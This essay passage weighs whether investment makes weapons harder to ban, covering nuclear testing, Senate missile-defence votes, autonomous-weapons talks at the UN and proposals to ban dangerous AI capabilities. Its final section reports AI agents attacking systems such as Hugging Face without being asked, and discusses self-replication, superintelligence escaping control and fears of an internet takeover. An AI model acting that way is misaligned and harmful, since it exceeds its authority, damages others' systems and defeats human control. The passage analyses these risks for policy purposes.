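In the 1990s the Clinton administration tried to win support for a complete ban on nuclear tests by promising the weapons laboratories a large programme of computer simulation and experiments, so that they could maintain the warheads without exploding any. The programme cost about $4.5 billion a year by 1999. The Joint Chiefs endorsed the treaty, but the laboratory directors gave it only qualified support. They told senators in October 1999 that they could not be sure the new methods would always be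 enough. A few days later the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

The organisations that had done the testing were less of an obstacle in 1999 than in 1963, but that year's treaty did much worse in the Senate. Nearly every Republican senator voted against it, and no payment to the laboratories could have changed that. The laboratories also had little reason to fight for the treaty, because they had received much of the money before the vote. They kept the programme after the treaty failed.

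Heavy investment in a weapon gives its owners more to bargain with, so side payments should get more expensive as a programme grows. These three cases fit that idea but don't prove it, because all involved nuclear arsenals that were already enormous.

### Local jobs or ideology?

If factories give a weapon political protection, senators whose states stand to gain from it should vote for it more often than other senators. Bernstein and Anthony (1974), in *The ABM Issue in the Senate, 1968–1970*, tested this on the votes over missile defences. They compared three possible influences on a senator's position: general ideology, party, and the expected economic benefit to the senator's state.

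Bernstein and Anthony used six votes from 1968, five from 1969 and three from 1970 to rank senators by how strongly they supported missile defences. This method works only if the votes form a consistent order, so that a senator who supports a severe restriction also supports the milder ones. The votes did form such an order, and the senators' ranks could be used to reproduce about 98% of the individual votes in 1968, 99% in 1969 and all of them in 1970.

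Ideology clearly explained the rankings, while party and expected economic benefits did not. Its influence became more apparent each year. Nearly all the senators who changed position moved into line with their general ideology. Bernstein and Anthony warned that local benefits probably mattered more in the House of Representatives, which they had not studied.

Later research on other weapons mostly agreed. Lindsay (1990) found that ideology predicted recorded votes on strategic weapons much better than local economic interests did. In *Congress and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (1991) examined the Trident submarine and the MX, Pershing II and anti-satellite missiles, and found that Congress had gained a great deal of influence over nuclear weapons since the 1960s.

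*Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* (2008) challenges this conclusion using important Senate votes from 1947 to 2000. It argues that earlier researchers defined economic interest too narrowly, counting only the money voters earned from supplying the military. A state that makes no weapons may still gain from what the military does, for example if it exports to countries that American forces protect. The article also notes that the effect of ideology on these votes changed greatly over the period. Both points weaken the older studies, but the first gives little support to the timing claim, which is about the money people make from a particular weapon.

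A better defence of the timing claim comes from the political scientist Rebecca Thorpe's *The American Warfare State*, which argues that earlier studies treated a defence dollar as equally important everywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two districts each have 5,000 defence jobs, but one has 500,000 jobs in total and the other has 50,000. Losing the defence jobs would be unpleasant for the first district and disastrous for the second, yet a study that counts only defence jobs treats the two as identical.

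Rebecca Thorpe mapped where the major arms companies were and followed their contracts down to the subcontractors, who eventually receive most of the money. She explained in UW Today's *Rebecca Thorpe studies military spending in new book 'The American Warfare State'* (2014) that the most consistent supporters of military spending in Congress came disproportionately from districts that relied heavily on it. These members had a reason to support it whatever was happening abroad.

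Thorpe's result and the older ones can both be right if local money has little effect on most legislators and a strong effect on a minority. That minority could matter a great deal to a treaty, because 34 senators can block one. But Thorpe's evidence is about budgets and wars, and members who always vote for defence spending might still accept a ban on one weapon if their district could make something else.

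### What recorded votes leave out

Recorded votes probably understate the influence of people with a stake in a weapon. The complete test ban that Kennedy wanted in 1963 never reached the Senate, so the Joint Chiefs' most effective resistance does not appear in any vote. Exemptions that officials add to a draft treaty to keep a military service happy don't appear in votes either.

Researchers have long suspected that contractors spread subcontracts across as many districts as possible to win support. If they succeed, almost every legislator has some local reason to protect the weapon, and comparing legislators will show little effect from local work even if the total effect is large.

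Ideology isn't entirely separate from local interest either. A town that has built bombers for forty years may elect a hawkish politician, whose votes will then count as ideological in a statistical study. But local interest can't explain all of ideology's apparent effect, because the senators' general ideology predicted their positions on missile defences, while their states' likely gains did not.

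Campaign donations are even harder to interpret. Military Times' *Defense contractors have donated millions to members of Congress, new report finds* (2026) reports that defence companies supply only a small percentage of the money going to Congress, but give plenty to members who can influence defence purchases. One recipient is Ken Calvert, a Republican who heads the House subcommittee in charge of the defence budget. He received more than $200,000 from contractors' political committees and senior executives in the first three months of 2026, according to NOTUS's *Defense Contractors Pump Big Money Into Congressional Campaign Accounts Amid Iran War* (2026). The committees of Lockheed Martin and RTX each gave $5,000 within about a week of the start of the Iran war.

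Companies donate to powerful legislators who already agree with them, so a donation followed by a favorable vote does not show that the money changed the vote. These records also don't link the donations to any weapons ban. They show that contractors want to stay on good terms with the people who write the budget. Those relationships would be useful if a ban ever threatened one of their products.

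### Submarines, bombing and gas

A military service may resist a ban because the weapon is central to how it plans to fight, even if few jobs depend on the weapon. The best test of this idea is Legro (1994), *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*. He compared three kinds of warfare that governments had singled out between the wars as inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships, bombing of non-military targets, and poison gas. Governments thought all three were militarily significant, and every government wanted to avoid them when the war began.

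Standard theories of organisations predict that armed services will resist every restriction, because they want freedom to act, prefer to attack, and are trained to use everything they have to win. Legro compared Britain and Germany and argued that resistance depends on a service's culture, meaning its beliefs about the best way to fight.

| Kind of warfare | Legal rule in 1939 | Fit with military culture | What happened |
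|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | A specific rule of 1936, accepted by Britain, Germany and dozens of other states | Close for German submariners, poor for the British navy, which valued battleships | Restraint collapsed soon after the war began |
| Bombing of cities | Only draft rules, which no government had adopted | Close for the British air force, weaker for the German one, which planned mainly to support the army | Restraint at first, then bombing on a huge scale |
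| Poison gas | The 1925 Geneva Protocol, with many reservations | Poor for both armies | Neither side used it against the other |

Military culture fits the results better than the strength of the law does. The submarine rule was clear and widely accepted, and it required a submarine to put a merchant ship's crew in a safe place before sinking the ship. It should have lasted longest if legal strength had decided the outcome, but it broke down first. The bombing of cities, which no treaty specifically covered, began more slowly.

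Legro was especially interested in accidents, which happened in all three kinds of warfare. When a weapon suited a service's way of fighting, officers tended to blame the enemy for an incident and point out the advantages of escalating. When it did not, they accepted that the incident was an accident, kept quiet about it and tried to reassure the other side. In December 1943, for example, German bombers raiding Bari in Italy hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas, and the gas injured hundreds of people. Allied commanders tried to hide what had happened instead of using it as a reason to start gas warfare.

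The comparison also separates the effect of doctrine from that of the amount of equipment. Germany started the war with only 57 submarines, but it produced tens of thousands of tonnes of poison gas. If stockpiles and factories made restraint difficult, gas should have been harder to control than submarines. Restraint depended more on whether the officers in charge had built their plans for victory around the weapon.

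Other explanations are possible. Britain depended on imports by sea, so submarines gave Germany a way to cut off supplies that gas did not, and both sides could retaliate with gas. A service's culture is also partly a judgement about which weapons work, so Legro's explanation overlaps with the low-utility explanation. The difference is that officers can keep believing in a weapon, or dismissing it, for years after the evidence has changed. The study covers two countries and three kinds of warfare, which is too few to measure how much each factor contributed. It also examines whether states kept to restrictions in wartime, not whether they agreed to them.

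### Does resistance grow with investment?

Military resistance often starts well before large investment. The Joint Chiefs were asking for missile defences when the system had only just reached the point where it might be feasible to produce. They also opposed limits on multiple warheads while the missiles were still in testing. The 1997 fight over landmines shows that the Chiefs may also resist a ban on a cheap weapon if their war plans rely on it. Even a campaign that begins before production may therefore be too late to avoid opposition from the armed services.

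Votes in Congress also show that spending had not yet made missile defences politically safe by 1970. In June 1968 Senator John Sherman Cooper, a Republican, proposed barring construction money for missile defences for a year. His amendment lost by 34 votes to 52, according to Voteview (*90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469*). In August 1970, with construction under way, he proposed removing $322.2 million for additional sites and lost by only 47 to 52, according to Voteview. Opposition had grown along with the programme, although the two proposals were not identical and some Democrats probably found it easier to oppose the system once Nixon was president.

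The F-22 fighter also shows how hard it is to identify support for a particular weapon. In September 1995, years before the aircraft entered full production, the House rejected a proposal to cut $1 billion from the $2.3 billion set aside for developing it. The vote was 126 to 293, according to Thorpe's *Appendix 5.2*, which lists the votes used in the book. On the same day, the House rejected a 3% cut to the whole defence bill by 124 to 296. The totals are so similar that most members were probably voting on defence spending in general rather than on the F-22 in particular.

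The best evidence of growing protection comes from weapons already in production. Thorpe writes that Congress failed to close a single weapons production line after the Soviet Union collapsed, even though presidents, defence secretaries and the Joint Chiefs testified that many of the programmes were no longer necessary. Legislators were protecting weapons that their own military no longer wanted, so military usefulness can't explain that protection. Congress does sometimes give up an expensive system, as when the House voted in 1975 to close the Safeguard site, but that programme had only one working site to protect.

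The influence of the armed services is therefore the best-supported part of the mechanism, and it comes from their plans and their access to the president as much as from money already spent. There is good evidence that local jobs help keep production lines open in districts that depend on them, but much weaker evidence that those jobs have blocked bans, and weaker evidence still that donations have. Acting before production would avoid a fight with factory towns, but a president would still have to persuade military leaders or overrule them.

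## Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of talks alongside growing investment

Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and armed forces have spent more on them almost every year since. So far, support for a ban has grown too. If investment makes a weapon harder to ban, support should have been strongest at the start, and the states that spent the most should have become less willing to accept a ban. The largest military powers oppose a treaty, but they already opposed one before most of the spending began.

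### The talks and the build-up

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held three informal meetings of experts and then set up a formal group of government experts in 2016. The table compares the talks with what armed forces were doing at the time.

| Year | UN talks | Money, doctrine, production and use |
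|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A UN report warns that the weapons might hit civilians by mistake; CCW parties agree to hold talks | A US directive on autonomy in weapons has been in force since November 2012 |
| 2014–16 | Three informal meetings; parties set up the expert group | All the component technologies exist by 2015 |
| 2017 | The expert group meets for the first time | A Turkish company unveils the Kargu attack drone |
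| 2019 | Parties agree on guiding principles | A Chinese defence white paper says war is evolving towards "intelligent" forms |
| 2020–21 | A review conference fails to open treaty negotiations | Kargu drones attack retreating fighters in Libya |
| 2022 | The United States and five allies propose non-binding principles; ten other delegations propose a new protocol | Russia invades Ukraine, and both sides come to rely on attack drones |
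| 2023 | Parties ask the experts for "elements of an instrument" | The United States reissues its directive and plans to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, for about $1 billion over two years |
| 2024 | Experts work through a draft text | Ukraine creates a separate drone service |
| 2025 | More than 40 states say they are ready to negotiate | The Pentagon requests $13.4 billion for autonomous systems; Russia creates its own drone service |
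| 2026 | Parties agree to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 | Semi-autonomous drones kill civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza |

The American budget figure covers aircraft, boats and vehicles that can steer themselves, including many that will never choose a target. China and Russia publish no comparable figures, though China paraded large uncrewed aircraft and submarines in Beijing in September 2025.

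The best estimate for Ukraine comes from Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. She estimated that about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, or roughly 0.5%, had AI guidance. She also estimated that letting a drone guide itself over the last stretch raised its chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%, mainly because jamming the radio link no longer stopped it. If that is even roughly right, the technology is far more useful than blinding lasers were.

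The American directive allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean that a person approves each attack. Before development and again before fielding, senior officials must review most weapons that choose their own targets.

Observers disagree about how much autonomous weapons are already used in combat. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, writes that they cause casualties every day in Ukraine. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that humans remain in control for now, though very remotely. According to ABC News, activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in only a few places.

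Much of this disagreement is about definitions. A typical AI-guided drone in Ukraine flies itself to a target that a pilot has already picked, so it isn't an autonomous weapon in the strict sense. But an army that owns such drones may need little more than new software to let them pick targets too. Even the Libyan case is unclear. The UN investigators wrote that the drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the fighters, which does not settle whether a person chose the targets.

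### Was there ever a time before investment?

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, two scholars of international relations, give reasons to doubt it. They argue that standards of acceptable conduct come from what armed forces do as well as from what diplomats write. As engineers design a weapon, officers test it and crews train on it, whatever they treat as normal gradually becomes the standard.

Air defence is an important example. Navies have used automatic guns such as the American Phalanx against incoming missiles since about 1980. In automatic mode, the gun finds, tracks and fires at a missile by itself, and the crew can only stop it. The crew of a Patriot missile battery may have only seconds to accept or reject the computer's identification of an aircraft. In 2003, Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down one British and one American plane, killing three airmen. Bode and Huelss argue that decades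 of practice, rather than any conference decision, made it acceptable to treat a few seconds and a veto as human control. If they are right, militaries had formed these habits some thirty years before the first UN meeting.

But these systems mostly attack missiles and aircraft, so their use did not settle whether a machine may select people as targets. In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), the lawyer Natalie Nunn proposes banning systems that select and attack people without meaningful human control, and regulating the rest. The older weapon most similar to the systems she would ban is probably the antipersonnel mine, which most states have banned.

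The reply is right about targets, but Bode and Huelss's argument still matters for the wording of a treaty. Armies could interpret "meaningful human control" by the standards of air defence, under which a soldier who approved a new human target every few seconds would satisfy the rule. A complete ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people, which the ICRC has recommended since 2021, would avoid this problem.

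Campaigners may also have wasted some of the time they had. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who addressed the CCW meeting in 2015, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that arms control groups kept saying the weapons were 20 to 30 years away, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". The Turkish company unveiled the Kargu in 2017. Later that year, in November, after Russell had spoken to another meeting, Russia's ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

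Militaries had already invested in autonomous weapons long before 2013, when automatic air defences and some radar-hunting missiles had been in service for years. For weapons that choose human targets, the period before investment lasted until at least 2017 and may not be completely over, since few armies seem to have built their plans around that ability.

### The conference of November 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting recorded by the UN (2026). The report included a set of elements for a future instrument. An earlier draft from December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had provisionally described the weapon as a combination of parts that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This was some progress, because SIPRI, a Swedish peace research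 institute, had found states still arguing over definitions in 2024. In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the draft elements. But Løvold calls the adopted report heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over the rights of observers that disrupted the first day. Delegations then made three very different proposals:

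- The United States wanted five years of discussion about non-binding guidelines.
- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.
- A clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028.

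The majority spent the last night weakening its own proposal so that Russia and the United States would stay on board. According to Løvold, the "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the text still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts agree on the outcome.

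The final text calls for states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 but does not settle whether it will be binding. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the work would identify which weapons the law of war prohibits and which ones states may keep under regulation, according to Sputnik's *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026). Prohibitions could therefore return to the text, though any party can remove them again.

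The parties have moved little since the earlier mandates. Under the 2021 mandate, quoted by the UN (2022), the experts were to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Under the 2023 mandate, quoted by the UN (2025), they were to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". In five years the task has grown from measures to elements to a whole instrument, but the consensus rule still gives every party a veto and no mandate has included the word "negotiate". In a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. Campaigners called it a "nothing burger". It is a small advance on the 2023 mandate but a defeat for most delegations, which wanted more.

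### The reasons each side gives

Russia and the United States say that existing law is enough because the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, already covers autonomous ones. American and British delegates have also argued that automated targeting could protect civilians by being more precise. Russell replies that this assumes armies would use autonomous weapons in the same places and about as often as they use piloted drones. More precise attacks could still kill more civilians if attacks became much more common.

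In 2025 the American delegation gave a broader reason, warning that a resolution on military AI could lead down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Military advantage is the other obvious reason, though diplomats mention it less. Blanchard writes that autonomy offers weapons that work without a radio link, react quickly, make up for a shortage of soldiers and cost little to lose. Russell suspects that the United States and Britain opposed a treaty in 2015 because they wanted to stay ahead of any enemy that developed AI weapons.

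The states that want a treaty mainly cite urgency and responsibility. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025), writing for a larger group, said the draft text was a good enough basis for negotiations, in which states could settle their remaining differences. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that states might be too late to catch up with the technology if they waited. The ICRC objects to letting an algorithm decide who lives and dies. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that this is "not something that you can fix with better technology" and that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law.

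Russell also appealed to self-interest. A tiny drone with three grams of explosive could kill a person at close range, and a shipping container might hold a million of them. Since nobody would have to steer each one, a small group could carry out a massacre. He compared this danger with that of cheap germ weapons, which helped persuade Nixon to renounce them. However, Nixon's generals had little use for germ weapons, whereas today's commanders want autonomous ones. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked Russell's argument far more than the Americans and British did.

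Some governments fall outside these camps. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) found that officials weigh many options in private, but the public debate makes it look as if the only question is whether to negotiate a treaty. Some officials think modest rules would remove the chance for strong ones, while others would accept guidance or a political declaration as a first step.

### Did positions harden as states invested?

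American and Russian opposition to a binding treaty has hardly changed. The United States was already unhappy with the case for one in 2015. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* reports that, at an earlier session of the expert group, both countries objected even to references to human control. *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) reports that they opposed a ban again in December 2021, together with Britain, India and Israel. Most of the American and Russian spending on such weapons came later. This suggests that the two countries opposed a treaty more because they expected the weapons to be useful than because they had already spent money on them, although the United States had a directive and a large drone fleet before the talks began.

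The United States has become less willing to support non-binding rules. In 2022, it was proposing principles and good practices with its allies, according to Reaching Critical Will. It voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026.

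The United States changed its position as Pentagon spending on autonomy was rising, but also after a new administration, hostile to many kinds of international rules, took office in January 2025. The 2025 vote is therefore weak evidence for either cause. The other countries voting no were Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, and Burundi has no autonomous weapons industry to protect.

Ukraine is a weak counterexample. It depends on drones more than almost any other country, yet Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* lists it among the 35 of the 85 attending states that signed the declaration in Spain. The declaration was not binding, so signing it imposed no legal obligations on Ukraine.

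Support for a treaty grew while the weapons spread. Soon after the 2021 conference, Russell counted 30 countries in favour. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026) reports that the number ready to negotiate from the draft text rose from over 40 to over 70 during a single week in March 2026. By November it was around 100. These counts measure slightly different things, and some of the growth is probably old supporters going on record. *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017) had already reported a majority in favour of a binding instrument. But the fighting in Ukraine has clearly not deterred most governments from supporting a treaty. As with blinding lasers, seeing real weapons may have made the danger easier to believe.

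Under the consensus rule, though, seventy more supporters made no difference to Russia's veto.

### What states could still ban

A treaty that covered everything in the draft definition would also ban automatic air defences, which no government that owns them will give up, so the realistic proposals are narrower.

One possibility is to ban only autonomous weapons below a certain weight and explosive charge. Supporters and opponents of a ban considered this at a meeting in Boston in 2019, using the 1868 ban on exploding bullets as a model. The major powers could keep autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft and give up only small weapons for killing people. Russell thinks this would be better than nothing, but he expects manufacturers to build weapons as close to the limit as they can and a black market to appear. Agreeing to the limit would also mean accepting that machines may decide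 whom to kill.

If states applied the 1868 limit of 400 grams to the explosive charge, the rule would ban Russell's three-gram drone but allow the Kargu-2, which carries about 1,400 grams. States might accept such a rule because their armies would lose very little, but it would not cover most of the attack drones now in use. A limit of several kilograms would cover many of them, but Russia and Ukraine would almost certainly refuse it during the war.

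Nunn's proposed ban on attacking people without human control is more ambitious. It matches what most people object to, and armies could still use autonomy against tanks, radars and missiles. But nobody can tell from the outside whether a drone's software is set to look for tanks or people. Nunn also proposes that armies keep records of each attack so investigators can check what the weapon did. These records would help only if governments agreed to share them.

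Nunn cites the CCW's history to argue that early, narrow bans work, while late restrictions run into difficulty. Her two examples of success, the bans on undetectable fragments and blinding lasers, covered weapons that commanders could easily do without, so they are poor guides to how states will treat a weapon that commanders want.

### Going ahead without the largest powers

States that want a binding treaty have two main ways round the veto. One uses the CCW itself. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that under Article 8 of the convention, a written proposal leads to a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties agree, or at least 65 of the 128. This looks achievable because around 100 states favour negotiations, though some of them may not be parties. But a majority can only call the conference, and opponents could attend and insist that it, too, adopt its text by consensus.

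The other option is to leave the talks, as campaigners did over landmines and cluster munitions. Uppsala University (2026) recommends a process with a fixed goal, a deadline, voting and a place for civil society, and accepts that the treaty would not bind the largest military powers at first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation*, which discusses the summit in Spain, similarly advises middle powers not to worry too much about whether the United States and China take part.

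Missing members would probably weaken a treaty on autonomous weapons more than they weakened the landmine ban, which most of the countries that had made landmines joined. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out, and India probably would too. China is harder to predict. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. The European states that left the mine treaty because of Russia have little reason to give up a newer weapon that could make up for their shortage of soldiers, and Ukraine could hardly join while it is fighting.

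A treaty without these states could still stop companies in member countries from making or selling the banned weapons. That matters because, as Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR, even criminals can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons. But many of the parts are ordinary civilian electronics, and a buyer refused in a member country could try a supplier in a country that had not joined. The treaty would also do little in the near term to restrain the armies most likely to use the weapons in a large war.

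## Dangerous AI capabilities: has the time before investment passed?

Investors have put far more money into artificial intelligence than anyone had put into gas shells by 1899 or blinding lasers by 1995. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, but its backers have spent much less than they announced, according to *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026). In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

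The time before investment has passed if all that money counts as investment in a weapon, but most of it pays for products that nobody proposes to ban. The proposals concern particular capabilities and uses of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and the table shows how much these differ.

| Capability or use | Does it exist in December 2026? | Who profits from it? | Who has it in budgets or plans? | Closest weapons case |
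|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that decides to launch nuclear weapons | No known case, but AI tools for commanders exist | Almost nobody, though contractors sell the tools | No state openly; the US, China and Russia are adding the tools | Nuclear weapons on the seabed |
| Help with making biological weapons | Partly | Nobody openly, but drug research uses similar skills | No state openly | Inspections for germ weapons in the 1990s |
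| Autonomous cyberattack | Yes | Criminals, and firms that sell the same skills for defence | State hackers already use AI | Air bombardment in 1907 |
| Self-replication | Some of the necessary skills exist | Almost nobody | Nobody openly | Germ weapons in 1969 |
| Fully automated AI research | Partly | The leading AI companies | The same companies | Multiple warheads in 1969 |
| Superintelligence | No | Nobody yet, but investors may expect to | Several AI companies have it as a goal | Gas shells in 1899, but with much higher hopes |

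A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons looks the easiest. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgment in a launch decision. But the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are all adding AI to their nuclear command systems to process information faster, and states have not agreed on any definitions or rules for human control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that the US strategy for linking its forces' command systems includes nuclear command. Investment is therefore building up around the launch decision. A president with a few minutes to choose from a list of options written by software would formally be in control, much as the crew of an automatic air defence gun is.

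AI capabilities that could help people make biological weapons are harder to ban, because the same skills have peaceful uses. Shaw and colleagues expect AI to make biological design feel less like specialist work and more like following a process with assistance, especially when users can run experiments remotely in automated laboratories. They add that engineering a pandemic would still not be easy.

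Self-replication means that a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running there without permission. Hardly anyone would profit from this, and, as with a germ, the model's owner can't be sure where it will spread.

### The case that it is too late

In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe concluded that efforts to control AI would face insurmountable challenges. They placed AI in a "dead zone" of technologies that are both widely used and hard to identify as military. Inspectors would have to look inside AI systems to tell military uses from civilian ones, and governments would refuse because that access would reveal too much about everything else they run. Vaynman and Volpe expected this to remain true even after people understood the technology better.

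Dodge and Hochberg add that a single model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon, with nothing for an inspector to count. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote that part of their article.)

The best argument for this view is that a company often can't give up the dangerous capability without also giving up a useful one. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair the software and the people who attack it. A ban on the skill would therefore threaten a legitimate business, whereas a ban on chemical weapons did not threaten ink makers.

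AI money has also entered politics through super PACs, which spent heavily in 2026. These American committees may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), those backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them.

One such lawmaker was Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York State Assembly and was running for Congress. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed the campaign finance records. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the analysis, the two largest networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores, who lost in June.

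Bores's defeat may frighten other legislators, but it doesn't show that the money decided the race, and not all of the money came from opponents of regulation. One of the two networks, Public First, celebrated the November results as a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the combined spending of cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million and finds that most of what they spent in competitive races went to losing candidates.

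The spending shows that the industry is now able and willing to fight rules it dislikes. It is much weaker evidence about bans on particular capabilities, because the fight was over general regulation by the states. No company has campaigned to let AI launch missiles, and companies might prefer a narrow ban to broad regulation.

### The case for banning what nobody has built

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines separately asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for.

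Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turned the idea into a draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. It measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Its main rules are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
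- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful type of AI chip, outside monitored sites.
- Nobody may do research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

The limit on chips reinforces the limits on training. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them need roughly a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Cheating with so few chips would be slow, and cheating on a large scale would need thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity.

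This design avoids part of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe identified, because inspectors don't have to tell military training from civilian training if both are illegal above the same size. But inspectors would need regular physical access to data centres, at least at first, so governments and companies would still worry about their secrets.

The draft is only partly a pre-emptive ban. Nobody has built superintelligence, but companies already train models above the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted computation. People could keep using existing models, much as the 1972 treaty on missile defences let both superpowers keep most of what they had built. But AI companies would lose the main way they improve their products.

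Scher and colleagues want governments to act soon mainly because verification will get harder. Chips will spread, more factories may learn to make them, and better methods will let developers do more with fewer chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today and that better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. After a little more than four years, somebody could train it within the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. The draft therefore also restricts research, although research is much harder to police than chips.

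A limit on training, like a ban on testing multiple warheads in 1969, has to come before developers learn what they need to know. This reason to act quickly is different from the usual one about budgets and lobbies.

Governments' willingness to sign depends largely on whether they think superintelligence can be controlled. If they expect it to obey its owner, they will see it as the most useful weapon imaginable, and the weapons record suggests they will refuse. They have more reason to sign if they expect nobody to be able to control it, because it would then be worthless to its owner and a threat to everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that it would probably escape human control. Their proposal therefore depends at least as much on persuading governments of this as on acting early, and they admit that the political will does not exist yet.

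Shaw and colleagues have a more modest plan. They bring AI companies, governments and weapons experts together to agree on restraint in nuclear and biological matters before the technology spreads. After their first conference, in April 2026, they published seven principles, including that humans must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They report that several leading AI companies and several states support the process, but that many firms and investors don't yet see such restraint as their responsibility. The next conference is in April 2027.

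### Was an earlier pause premature?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an unusually clear example of the prematurity objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when thousands of people signed a letter asking for a pause. He argued that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later models. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

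Amodei now thinks that current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and because in the summer of 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet.

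This is the Collingridge dilemma in practice. By the time Amodei thought a slowdown was worthwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Even if Amodei is right about what researchers could have learned in 2023, governments could have used the time to build ways to check on training, which would be valuable now.

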